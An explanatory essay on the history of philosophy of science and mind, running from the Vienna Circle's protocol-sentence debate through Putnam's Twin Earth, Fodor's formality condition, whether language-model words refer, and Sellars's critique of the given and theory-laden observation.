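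Only the whole is a protocol sentence, and it can be true even when a clause inside it is false. Scientists can therefore use this form to record a lie or a hallucination as such.

The name "Otto" is vague. Neurath suggested replacing it with "the man whose photograph is no. 16 in the file", but then somebody has to describe the photograph. He concluded that science has no perfectly clear sentences to start from. Scientists are "like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea", since they can never take it into dry dock and start again with the best materials. They can revise any sentence, including a protocol, but only while relying on other sentences, just as the sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others.

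To show that protocols can also be rejected, Neurath imagines a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon writes that at 3:16 he perceived a table and nothing else was in the room, and with his right he writes the same about a bird. A consistent science cannot include both reports, so scientists have to reject at least one. If they may reject a protocol for conflicting with another protocol, they may also reject one for conflicting with well-tested laws.

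Neurath compared testing protocol sentences to running a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and sentences accepted so far. If someone puts in a protocol sentence that leads to a contradiction, a bell rings, and the operators must either replace that sentence or rebuild the machine. It made no difference to Neurath whose protocol sentence it was, and he was prepared to discard one of his own in favour of one of Kalon's. He called it a historical accident that people cling more stubbornly to their own.

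Because protocol sentences are nested, everyone can agree that Kalon wrote both records and still reject one record's description of the room. Scientists usually dismiss an observation in this way. But they can also be wrong about what an observer wrote, for instance because of a printer's error, so Neurath was right that any layer can be rejected.

### Protocols as a matter of choice

Carnap replied in *On Protocol Sentences* (1932, translated 1987) that he and Neurath had described two ways of setting up the language of science, and that both were legitimate.

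To explain the first, he imagines a machine that displays numbered disks. People notice that disks 1 and 4 appear together in light rain, 1 and 5 in heavy rain, 2 and 4 in light snow, 2 and 5 in heavy snow, and 3 and 4 in light hail. They compile a dictionary in which 3 means "hail" and 5 means "hard", and can interpret 3 and 5 as heavy hail even if they have never seen that pair. They can interpret a man's noises in the same way if he says "re bim" whenever it rains lightly. These noises are protocols, but they are events outside the language of science, so they cannot contradict anything. If he says that the rain is both light and heavy, his translators revise the dictionary.

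They can also choose between two dictionaries. One translates "re" as "it is raining", which is usually what people want to know. The other translates it as "his body is in a rain-observing state", which is more reliable because it may still be true when he has only heard something that sounds like rain.

Under the second plan, people paint "it is raining" on the disk and teach the man to speak their language. His reports are then sentences of science, and they can be false. Neurath required such reports to have a special form. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher outside the Circle, had suggested to Carnap that any sentence about a particular place and time could serve as a protocol. Carnap now thought this was the best arrangement.

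His example is a test of the law of the pendulum, *T* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *T* is the time of one swing, *l* the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A physicist records that her pendulum is 245.3 cm long and that 20 swings take 63 seconds. The law predicts

*T* = 2π√(245.3 / 981) ≈ 3.14 seconds,

and she measured 63/20 = 3.15 seconds, which is close enough. Her protocol is about a pendulum and a clock, and normally the test stops there. If someone doubts her reading, she can have the clock checked, bring in a second observer, or ask a physiologist to confirm that she had no fever and had taken no narcotic. Each of these checks ends with further sentences that people decide to accept, and they could test those too.

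Popper published his own account in 1934. He defined a *basic statement* as a statement that an observable event is occurring in a certain place at a certain time. He took a problem from the nineteenth-century philosopher Jakob Fries. If we may accept a statement only when other statements justify it, the justification never ends. To stop it, we must either accept something dogmatically or appeal to perceptual experience. Popper did not think that experience could justify a statement, because only statements stand in logical relations to one another. He held that testers should continue until they reach statements they can easily agree on, and then decide to accept them, as a jury decides on a verdict. If they later disagree, they can resume the test.

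Popper complained that Neurath gave no rules for when to strike out a protocol. Without such rules, anyone could save a favourite theory by deleting the reports that conflict with it. Popper's own rules also let a theory survive a few stray conflicting reports, unless those reports point to an effect that others can reproduce.

### Would a consistent fairy tale be science?

Moritz Schlick thought his colleagues had lost contact with the facts. In *The Foundation of Knowledge*, Schlick (1934) argued that if scientists may correct any sentence to make it agree with the others, truth can consist only in agreement among sentences. A consistent fairy tale would then be as true as a chemistry textbook. Its author could remove any conflict with chemistry by setting the story on a distant star, where nobody can check it, or by insisting that the chemists change their statements instead of hers.

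Keeping whichever sentences require the fewest changes elsewhere would not help. Schlick pointed out that someone must first decide which sentences to count, and jokes and lies would have to be counted too unless we considered where each sentence came from.

Neurath could require science to include protocols, but this would not exclude fairy tales, because a storyteller can write protocols, with names and times, in which Otto perceives a dragon. In his reply, Neurath said that several consistent systems are possible, but that scientists choose among them on practical grounds and in practice have few to choose from. Hempel (1935), in *On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth*, credited Neurath with raising the first doubts about the older view of truth, and defended him. He agreed that true and invented protocols do not differ logically. In his view, the true ones are those that scientists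 of our culture actually adopt, which is a matter of historical fact. He held that scientists largely agree about which to adopt because their training has conditioned them to respond to similar situations with similar sentences.

Ayer soon pointed out that the fairy tale can also include the sentence "scientists of our culture adopt these protocols and no others". If Hempel requires only that such a sentence be in the system, the fairy tale meets his criterion. If he requires that scientists really do adopt the protocols, he is appealing to a fact about scientists, and truth is no longer just agreement among sentences.

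The best way to tell a real report from an invented one seems to be by how it came about. A novelist can write anything about the weather, but she cannot make the disks of Carnap's machine turn by writing. Likewise, what is in front of people causes them to make some reports, but it did not cause the story about Otto and the dragon. Neurath and Hempel could say this in physical language, but they would then be agreeing with Schlick that the origin of a sentence matters. Schlick also gave the example of a tourist who checks a guidebook's statement about a cathedral's spires by looking at the cathedral. Neurath could say that she ends up with another sentence, such as "I count two spires", but she gets that sentence by looking, not by comparing it with the rest of the guidebook.

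### Schlick's affirmations

Schlick's own remedy is to look for sentences that nobody could have reason to correct. He asks what he would do if every book and teacher agreed with one another but contradicted much of what he observed. On Neurath's view, he ought to give up his own reports, since the conflicting statements far outnumber them. Schlick says he would never do so. He would exclaim, "What I see, I see!" and would sooner regard everyone else as dreaming than give up his reports.

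Schlick attributed this certainty to what he called *Konstatierungen*, or affirmations, such as the thought "Here now blue" at the moment of seeing blue, and not to protocols. The protocol "M. S. perceived blue" on a certain day in April 1934 is a hypothesis, because memories and written records can be wrong. We can understand most factual sentences without knowing whether they are true. But "here" and "now" have a definite meaning only when somebody attends to what they point at. So, he argued, anyone who understands an affirmation has already compared it with the facts and found it true. In this one respect it resembles "all bachelors are unmarried", which a person also cannot understand and still doubt.

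For the same reason, nobody can write an affirmation down. Once it is written, "here" and "now" no longer refer to what they did, and if the writer replaces them with a place and a date, the result is a protocol. Schlick therefore thought that affirmations come at the end of a test, and he did not claim that science is built on them. For example, an astronomer predicts that a star will appear at the cross-wires of a telescope, and whoever looks has the momentary satisfaction of seeing the prediction come true.

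Carnap told Schlick that he did not see how anyone could derive a sentence containing "here", "now" and a gesture from the hypothesis under test. The telescope shows why this matters. "Here now a bright point on a black line" does not mention a star, a telescope or ten o'clock. It bears on the prediction only if the observer also believes that she is looking through the right telescope at the right time, and that belief is a hypothesis. However certain the affirmation is, it does not make the result of the test certain. (Wilfrid Sellars later denied that it could be certain in the way Schlick supposed.)

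### Public reports and private reasons

By 1935 Carnap had settled on the language of ordinary observable things for protocols, and the dispute gave him good grounds for doing so. The pendulum test needs no sentence about sense data, and when somebody questions a reading, people check the clock and the observer. There is also less reason to retreat from "the clock shows 5:37" to "I seem to see a clock" if protocols may be fallible, because the retreat was attractive mainly for seeming harder to get wrong. Carnap could therefore give up the private basis of the *Aufbau* without losing anything science needed for its tests. This argument supports physicalism only about language, and Carnap did not claim more for it.

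Carnap also kept one point from his earlier view. A scientist can use a colleague's report only by hearing or reading it, so all her testing passes through her own perceptions. He treated this as a fact about causes, namely that whatever influences her thought must first affect her senses and brain. But it also raises a question about reasons. If one committee accepts "the pendulum took 63 seconds" after timing the pendulum, and another accepts the same sentence after tossing a coin, the first has a reason that the second lacks. Popper could say that the rules of testing forbid tossing coins, but if perception only motivates a decision and never justifies it, he still has to explain why the rules should favour observation.

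Carnap's study of the man who says "re" suggests that observing is better than guessing because reports based on observation have usually turned out to be right. But the people translating the man's speech learn this by comparing what he says with the weather they observe, so they have to trust their own reports first. Neurath would tell them to rely on those reports for now and check them later. That describes well how scientists proceed, but it does not explain why an observation should count for more than a guess that fits the accepted sentences equally well.

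## Methodological solipsism from Carnap to Fodor

Carnap began the *Aufbau* with one person's experiences, as a solipsist would have to, and called this procedure "methodological solipsism". He did not share the solipsist's belief that only one's own mind exists. Hilary Putnam used the phrase in 1975 for an assumption about psychological states, which he attacked. Jerry Fodor then defended a claim about mental processes under the same name in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980).

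| Philosopher | Thesis | Attitude to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carnap | It is possible to define every scientific concept from one stream of experience | Adopts it as a method |
| Putnam | Psychological states presuppose nothing outside the person who is in them | Attacks it |
| Fodor | Mental processes respond only to the form of representations | Defends it |

### Experience without an owner

In section 64 of the *Aufbau*, Carnap explained that he was adopting the method of solipsism but not its doctrine. In the next section he added that the given has no subject, which is puzzling because he had just said he would start with one person's experiences.

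Carnap's reason was that "my experience" means something only in contrast with someone else's, and at the start of the construction there is nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that phrases such as "my experience" belong to his informal commentary, and that the system itself defines the subject of experience only at a high level.

Carnap seems right that he can start from experiences without assigning them to an owner. Deciding whose experiences to include may appear to bring in an owner, but his basic relation, remembered similarity, can separate one person's experiences from another's without reference to people. A person remembers only her own experiences, so if the list contained two people's experiences, the pairs linked by this relation would form two unconnected networks.

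Neurath complained in 1932 that adding the word "methodological" did not make solipsism any more useful. Carnap had distinguished a person's own protocols from other people's, because a person can use someone else's only by reading or hearing them. Neurath rejected the distinction because he had to read his own notes too.

Neurath was right about notes, but a woman who reads a note also sees it, and she doesn't need a second note to know that she sees it. So Carnap's distinction still holds for what a person perceives at the moment. Neurath's complaint was also about how scientists test their theories, and it does not show that a construction from one stream of experience is impossible.

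### Twin Earth

Putnam attacked the assumption that no psychological state, properly so called, presupposes the existence of anyone or anything except its subject. He found it in Descartes and in most later philosophy of mind. Jealousy does not fit the assumption, since a man cannot be jealous of a rival who does not exist. A psychologist who accepts it has to redefine jealousy so that a man could be jealous of a rival he had hallucinated. Putnam called states that fit the assumption *narrow* and all others *wide*.

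Philosophers had combined this assumption with two views about meaning:

- To know what a word means is to be in a certain narrow state.
- The meaning of a word determines its *extension*, the set of things it is true of.

If both views are correct, two people in the same narrow state must use a given word to refer to the same things. Putnam described a case in which they do not. Twin Earth is a distant planet just like ours, except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. This liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, an Earthman named Oscar has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.

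1. Oscar and his double are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, and his double's is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. So a narrow psychological state does not determine the extension of a word.

Putnam supported step 2 by considering how people explain such words. When Oscar points to a glass and says "this is water", he means the word to cover any liquid that is the same as the one in the glass and as most of what his neighbours call water. Finding out which liquids those are takes chemistry. If a traveller had given Oscar a bottle of XYZ, Oscar would have wrongly called it water. In this respect "water" is like "here", which refers to a different place depending on where the speaker is.

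Someone might reply that XYZ is another kind of water. Human bodies also consist largely of water, so Oscar's double cannot be an exact copy of him. Another of Putnam's examples avoids both problems. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" was true only of elms, because he relied on speakers who knew the difference. He called this reliance the division of linguistic labour. If people on Twin Earth have swapped the two words, Putnam's double means beeches when he says "elm", although nothing in his head is different.

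The argument leaves us free to say either that "water" has one meaning on both planets but different extensions, much as "I" does when different people say it, or, as Putnam did, that words with different extensions differ in meaning, in which case "meanings" are not in the head. Neither option implies that Oscar and his double reason or behave differently. In a passage reproduced in the course handout *Problem Set 06*, Putnam later admitted that he had wavered between concluding that meanings are not in the mind and concluding that the mind is not in the head.

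Phenomenalists who follow Mill can accept the example. Oscar and his double have had the same experiences, but different experiences were possible on the two planets, because analysing the two liquids would have given different results. So the extension of "water" might still depend on actual and possible experience together, though it cannot depend only on the experiences the speaker has had.

### The formality condition

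Fodor holds that someone who thinks that Marvin is melancholy stands in a certain relation to an inner representation with that content, and that someone who hopes he is melancholy stands in a different relation to the same representation. He also holds that mental processes are computations, which work on representations only by their form, or roughly their shape. A child who adds two columns of figures by rule, for example, follows the same steps whether the figures stand for apples or debts. Mental processes therefore have no access to whether a representation is true or what it refers to. Fodor calls this the *formality condition*.

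This condition still applies to a mind that has senses. Fodor compares the senses to devices that write symbols on a computer's tape. What the computer does next depends on the symbols, and it would do the same if Descartes's demon had typed them.

Fodor's main example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. It stacked simulated blocks on request, reported where they were, remembered where they had been, made simple plans and discussed all this in typed English. Winograd had set up the computer's memory to contain the data it would have contained if the blocks had been real. Suppose a user tells the program to put a red block on a green one that has a pyramid on top. The program finds the pyramid's record, changes its location to the table, and then changes the red block's record. It could go through the same steps if a camera supplied the records and a mechanical arm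 moved real blocks. Fodor said that all the program's beliefs were false, which made no difference to it, and called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot".

Fodor attributed less to a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28". Fodor denied that the machine had referred to Roberts, because only the programmer interprets the printout as being about him. This seems inconsistent with what he said about SHRDLU. If SHRDLU's records refer to nothing, it is hard to see how it could have false beliefs about blocks.

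Fodor defends the formality condition by arguing that people act on the world as they represent it. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. If we know that he thinks of her as Jocasta, we can expect him to court her, but we can predict little if we know only which woman he wants to marry, and not how he thinks of her. Psychologists therefore have to distinguish his thought about Jocasta from a thought about his mother, even though both concern the same woman. The condition lets them do so because the two thoughts can involve representations of different forms.

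Fodor also asks us to imagine trying to obey the instruction "do this if *P* is true, whether or not you believe *P*". Once someone has done all she can to find out whether *P* is true, she has a belief about it and nothing further to act on. He compares the instruction to the advice to buy low and sell high.

Fodor thought that a psychology of the relations between thoughts and their objects was possible in principle but not in practice. Such a psychology would need laws that connect thoughts of salt with salt. The phrase "what Granny likes with her herring" picks out salt but does not occur in any law, and Fodor doubted that "salt" does either. The psychologist would need a description such as "NaCl", and would have to wait for other scientists to supply one for everything people think about. Fodor was not a solipsist, however. He did not doubt that Roberts won 28 games, or that he could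 think about Roberts.

### Objections and a change of mind

Fodor's standard for laws is too strict. Zoologists did not need a complete theory of stars to discover that some birds navigate by them, and a psychologist can likewise study how people recognise salt before chemistry is complete. Fodor himself argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics have laws whose terms do not match any kind in physics.

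Twin Earth poses a more serious difficulty. Fodor claimed that two thoughts differ in content only if they differ in form. Oscar's thought and his double's have the same form, but one is about H₂O and the other about XYZ. In 1979, Tyler Burge extended such cases to beliefs. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. If his community had used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh too, he would have had a different, true belief, even if he were the same inside. Psychologists explain behaviour by what people believe and want, so their explanations involve wide states after all if these examples are right.

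In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that Oscar and his double share a *narrow content*, a rule that assigns an object of thought to each environment. It assigns H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. We cannot express this content in words, because our word "water" already refers to H₂O. In the same book, Fodor also tried to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another, though in 1980 he had seen no practical hope of doing so. Cows cause people to think "cow", but so do horses on dark nights. He proposed that the thought is about cows because horses would not cause it if cows did not, whereas cows would still cause it if horses did not.

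By 1994, in *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor had concluded that psychology could do without narrow content. He held that its laws concern ordinary wide content and are implemented by computations that respond only to form. This requires form and content to correspond reliably, and he argued that they do. Nobody actually meets XYZ, and people who act successfully usually know when two of their ideas are about the same person. Oedipus is an exception, since he did not know that the woman he married was his mother, and his actions ended in disaster as a result.

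So Fodor changed his mind about content but kept the formality condition. He could do this because they answer different questions. Let *s* be the state of a system, *p* the next symbol it receives, and *e* its environment and history. The formality condition says that the next state is

*s*′ = *F*(*s*, *p*),

with *e* affecting the process only through *s* and *p*. What the state refers to may be

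*r* = *G*(*s*, *e*),

which depends on *e* directly. Suppose that two copies of SHRDLU receive the same symbols, one from a camera above real blocks in Paris and the other from a camera above similar blocks in Rome. Every step of their processing is the same. But if their records are about anything, they are about different blocks, and if somebody moves a block in Rome while the camera is off, a record there becomes false while its counterpart in Paris remains true. Twin Earth refutes the claim that *s* alone determines *r*. It is no objection to *F*.

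### Do the words of a language model refer?

Philosophers now argue about *G* for language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Such a model can easily print the sentence about Roberts. It also meets the formality condition by design, since it converts text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates only with those.

Rhee (2026) reviews the dispute in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from linguistic form lacks the connection between words and the world that gives words meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that the words in a text have histories of use, so text is more than form. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because others have passed his name down to them. If a model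 belongs to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him too. On this view, the model is in the same position as Putnam with elms.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that nobody can borrow a word's reference without intending to. It takes this requirement from Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired many of these arguments. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. If a model cannot intend to use a name as others do, the name's history is not enough to make the model's use of it refer to what theirs does.

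Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a possible answer from Patrick Butlin. Non-experts defer to experts by adjusting how they use a word, and training similarly adjusts a model's use of words to fit human usage. This partly answers the objection, because Kripke used the speaker's intention to distinguish people who continue an old use from people who start a new one, and training generally makes a model continue the old use. Whether that amounts to deference depends on whether deferring is something the speaker has to *do*, and Kripke's example does not settle this.

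Perhaps the model's words refer, as the words in a library book do, even though the model itself does not. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises a problem for this comparison, which it calls novel reference. If a model coins a name for something nobody has named before, the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

Other philosophers look inside the model. Researchers have found that the vectors in Llama-2 models encode where places are and when events happened. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a mapping between internal states and the world does not show that the states represent the world, because models that respond to different properties may have similar internal geometries. Newman would have agreed, because a shared structure is too easy to find to show that one thing represents another.

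As Rhee reports, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière therefore also require the states to carry information about the world and to have been selected because they carry it. The second condition is hard to apply. Training to predict text rewards a model for continuing a false sentence as its author did, so it selects for information about what people write. This is often also information about the world, because people often write the truth, but training that rewarded only true answers would meet the condition more clearly.

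One could instead deny that a word's meaning depends on its links to the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models count against externalism and favour inferentialism, on which a word's meaning is its role in inferences. Models handle inferences well, so their words can more easily have meaning on this view. But "water" had the same role in inferences for Oscar and his double, so an inferentialist must still explain why the word was true of a different liquid for each of them, or deny that it was.

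Externalism has an odd consequence. Suppose the books written on Earth and Twin Earth before 1750 were identical, and engineers trained a model on each collection with the same settings. The two models would have the same vectors and give the same answers. If their words refer at all, "water" would refer to H₂O in one and XYZ in the other, but nobody could tell which was which by examining the models.

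## The myth of the given and theory-laden observation

Fodor's formality condition may help explain how a mind responds to its inputs, but not why those inputs give anyone a reason to believe something. Many phenomenalists answer that a person simply knows what she is experiencing, and that the rest of her knowledge is based on this. Philosophers call experience in this role *the given*.

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers attacked the given in two ways that are easy to confuse. Wilfrid Sellars argued that experience without concepts cannot justify a belief. N. R. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn argued that what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. The first claim is about what gives people reasons for their beliefs and the second is about what causes their observations, so either could be true without the other. Even if beliefs never affected how anything looked, people might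 still need concepts to learn anything by looking. And even if expecting a red card made it look redder, people might still be entitled to trust their eyes, as long as their eyes were usually right.

### Sellars's inconsistent triad

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), accepts that people see that things are so without inferring it. He rejects the idea that some of this knowledge presupposes no other knowledge and supports all the rest. He begins with a puzzle about sense data. What people know are facts, such as the fact that a patch is red, but what they are supposed to sense is the patch, which is not a fact. Sense-datum theorists close the gap by treating sensing as a kind of knowing. Sellars argues that they are then committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

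- **A.** If a person senses a red patch, she knows without inference that it is red.
- **B.** Nobody has to learn to sense red patches.
- **C.** People do have to learn to know such facts as that a patch is red.

B implies that a newborn baby can sense a red patch without having learned anything. A then implies that the baby knows the patch is red, which contradicts C.

If a theorist gives up A, sensing may still be necessary for knowledge, but it is not itself knowledge and so cannot be the knowledge that supports the rest. Giving up B separates sense data from itches, tickles and afterimages, which nobody learns to have and which were supposed to be familiar examples of sense data. Giving up C means that babies can classify things before acquiring any concepts, whereas empiricists had usually held that classification takes learning.

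Sellars also explains why theorists wanted to hold on to A. A person can wrongly think she sees a red triangle, but she can't have a false sensation of one, so the sensation seemed a safer place to start. But sensations can't be false only because, like toothaches, they are neither true nor false.

Sellars offers little support for C and relies mostly on empiricists' acceptance of it. Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, argues that the triad therefore refutes only theorists who think that knowing a fact is making a judgement. Others could say that a person is directly acquainted with the patch's being red, and that this acquaintance is neither a judgement nor learned. Vinci finds no argument against them in the 1956 essay and reconstructs one using an earlier paper by Sellars. In his reconstruction, "she sees red" is an incomplete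 way of saying that she sees *that* something is red. This is a claim about language, which a defender of acquaintance has little reason to accept.

Vinci also suggests that judgements such as "there is something red" escape the triad because they do not classify any particular thing. But making that judgement seems to require the ability to classify things as red.

### The necktie shop

A phenomenalist might start instead from how things look, since "the tie looks green to me" seems safer than "the tie is green". Sellars tells a story to show that people could not learn to talk this way first.

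John sells neckties and has only seen them in daylight. After his shop gets electric light, he offers a customer, Jim, what he calls a handsome green tie. Jim takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John suggests that electricity changes the colour of ties, but Jim persuades him that this would be a strange change. After that, when somebody in the shop asks what colour the tie is, John stifles the urge to say "it is green" and says "it is blue", which he infers rather than sees.

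Later John learns to say "it looks green". On Sellars's account, when John says "I see that the tie is green", he attributes to his experience the claim that the tie is green, and he endorses that claim. When he says "it looks green", he attributes the same claim to his experience without endorsing it, so he isn't reporting a new and more modest kind of fact. It follows that nobody can understand "looks green" without understanding "is green".

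This account explains how a tie can look red without looking any particular shade of red. The claim in an experience can be unspecific, just as a person can believe that an obelisk is tall without believing that it is any particular height. A red sense datum, by contrast, would have to have some exact shade.

The phenomenalist can point out that a thing is green if and only if it would look green to standard observers in standard conditions. Sellars agrees that this is a necessary truth, but he denies that it defines "green". It is necessary because "standard conditions" *means* conditions in which things look the colour they are. To tell a tie's colour by looking, John must know which light is suitable, and he could hardly have learned that without noticing the colours of things. Sellars avoids the circle by saying that John acquires his habits of response one at a time, but has no concept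 of green until he has many related concepts as well.

A sense-datum theorist may reply that sense data have a more basic redness, which does not depend on "looks". Sellars asks how the theorist could convince anyone that such items exist except by asking them to reflect on how things look. That is a fair question about how we learn of sense data, but it does not settle what tables consist of. Gases consist of molecules, even though people understood talk of gases before talk of molecules.

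If the argument from the necktie shop succeeds, it weakens the phenomenalist claim about meaning. C. I. Lewis tried to explain "there is a doorknob" in terms of "she seems to see a doorknob", but on Sellars's account, only someone who already understands "doorknob" can understand the second sentence. The argument does less damage if a translation has to preserve only truth conditions, because two sentences can be true in the same circumstances whichever one people learn first. Carnap's *Aufbau* mostly avoids this objection because it begins with a basic relation of remembered similarity rather than with how things look.

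### Can experience justify a belief without concepts?

Some philosophers give up A and deny that this weakens their position much. They hold that sensing a red patch can justify the belief that the patch is red, even though the sensing is not itself knowledge. Richard Fumerton says such justification requires acquaintance with three things. A man is justified in believing that he is in pain if he is acquainted with the pain, with his thought that he is in pain, and with the correspondence between the two. He needs no further belief as evidence.

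Laurence BonJour was a leading critic of the given in 1985 but later defended it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts features of the content of conscious experience itself as given, but not whatever that content represents. The given includes feelings and conscious thoughts as well as colours and sounds. He allows that people can be mistaken about it, because they have to classify an experience to form a belief about it, and they may classify it wrongly. On his later view, a person can check whether her description of an experience fits by comparing it with the experience, because she is conscious of both.

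A follower of Sellars can answer with a dilemma that BonJour himself once raised. If seeing the fit means recognising *that* the description fits, then it is another judgement, which needs concepts and its own justification. If it is not a judgement, it may cause the person to believe something, but it is unclear how it gives her a reason to believe it.

In an old example, a woman glances at a speckled hen and has a visual experience with 48 speckles in it. She guesses that there are 48, and her thought corresponds to her experience, but she is not justified. She would have been justified if there had been three. Fumerton can say that she is acquainted with the correspondence only when there are three. But the difference seems to lie in what she can recognise, which depends partly on learning. So Sellars is probably right that experience supports a definite belief only for someone with suitable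 concepts. It does not follow that she relies on other *beliefs* as evidence, since she can be justified in believing that there are three speckles without citing how she learned to count.

Sellars wanted the stronger conclusion. He held that "this is green" expresses knowledge only if such reports are reliable signs of green things and the speaker knows that they are. Reliability alone would be too little, because a thermometer is reliable too. So every observation presupposes general knowledge. (He made a related objection to Schlick's affirmations: a speaker who follows a rule for using "green" must already be aware that the thing is green.)

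This threatens a regress, since people presumably learn that their reports are reliable from earlier observations. Sellars replies that John's earlier responses need not have been knowledge when he made them. John only needs to remember now that the ties were green when he called them green. Sellars says that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it "in the logical space of reasons", where a person can justify what she says, and not describing it.

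However, by the same standard John needs a reason to think his memory is reliable, and he can hardly get one without using his memory. The standard also seems too high. A three-year-old who fetches the green cup when asked appears to know that it is green, though she has no opinion about whether her reports are reliable. Sellars would have to say that she doesn't yet know this. William Alston complained that arguments like Sellars's confuse knowing something with knowing that one knows it.

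If Sellars's stronger conclusion is correct, it refutes the phenomenalist claim about justification. Beliefs about tables could not get all their support from experience, because reports of experience would depend on beliefs about lamps, eyes and speakers. Sellars thought that reports of experience and beliefs about objects support each other, and that science is rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". But his conclusion does not refute the phenomenalist claim about existence. Mill could accept all of this and still say that a table is a permanent possibility of sensation, and that people need to know a good deal before they can find one.

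### Theory in reports, in attention and in perception

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Hanson imagined Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thinks the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun climb, while Kepler, who thinks the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away. Hanson denied that the two men first have the same experience and then interpret it differently, since neither is aware of interpreting anything. He called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking. Kuhn made similar claims in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), writing that Galileo saw a pendulum where followers of Aristotle saw a stone on a chain falling with difficulty.

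A theory might affect an observation in at least three places:

- **The report.** Calling a swinging stone a pendulum commits the speaker to some physics, even if the stone looks the same to everyone.
- **Attention.** In a study of 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules. Twenty of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, although most of the twenty had looked straight at it.
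- **Perception itself.** Two people might attend to the same part of the same object and still have different visual experiences because they believe different things.

The examples from Hanson and Kuhn clearly show that observers' theories affect their reports, but not that they affect perception, because Kepler and Tycho may have had the same experience and drawn different conclusions without noticing that they did so. Experiments are needed to determine whether theories affect perception too.

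### The playing cards

Bruner and Goodman (1947), in *Value and Need as Organizing Factors in Perception*, complained that psychologists had treated the perceiver as a "passive recording instrument". Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, reported an experiment that Kuhn later made famous. They showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time. One to four of the five were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After each exposure the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

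The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but about a tenth of the trick cards defeated them even at a full second. Experience of trick cards helped a great deal:

| What the student had already seen | Exposure needed for a trick card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 ms |
| Normal cards only | 420 ms |
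| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

(No student saw more than four trick cards, so a simple average of these figures could not be as low as 114. Bruner and Postman presumably averaged in two different ways, and the trend matters more than the exact numbers.) Practice with normal cards did not help, which suggests that the students were learning to expect trick cards, not just getting used to the apparatus.

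All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of them saw red spades or clubs as purple, brown, "rusty black" or some other compromise. Only 15 per cent gave such answers for normal red cards, although the experimenters had used the same paint on both. Sixteen students became confused, including one who was no longer sure "what a spade looks like".

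Expectation plainly affected what the students said, but its effect on what they saw is less clear. A student who made out the shape of a spade but no definite colour could reasonably guess that it was black. Reports of purple cards are harder to explain as guesses. But Bruner and Postman observed that colours look unstable in very brief exposures, and a student torn between red and black might have reported a colour in between.

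They also cite an experiment by Karl Duncker that is less open to this objection, because people matched colours instead of naming them. He showed people a leaf and a donkey cut from the same green felt, both lit by a hidden red light. People set a colour wheel to 60 degrees of green to match the leaf, but only 39 to match the donkey.

The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's replication database lists one repetition of the card experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and records the outcome as mixed. It quotes their conclusion that their findings do not fit an interpretation in terms of "resistance to incongruities". Even the original results give Kuhn's argument limited support, because the students recognised nearly nine in ten trick cards within a second, and scientists can usually look for longer.

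### Fodor against Churchland

Fodor argued in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that perception is largely closed off, or *encapsulated*, from a person's beliefs. His main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Someone who measures the lines knows that they are equal, but one still looks longer. If even this belief can't change how the lines look, a belief about the solar system is unlikely to change how the dawn looks. Fodor accepted that the visual system makes its own assumptions, for example about how edges meet in three dimensions. But he thought that all humans share them, so scientists with rival theories can still observe the same things.

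Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that Fodor had picked an example that suited his case. People can learn to switch at will between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. People who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down can move around normally after a week or two. Nerve fibres also run from higher parts of the brain back to the areas that process vision. And if everyone's visual system makes the same assumptions, everyone's observations are laden with the same theory, which may be false.

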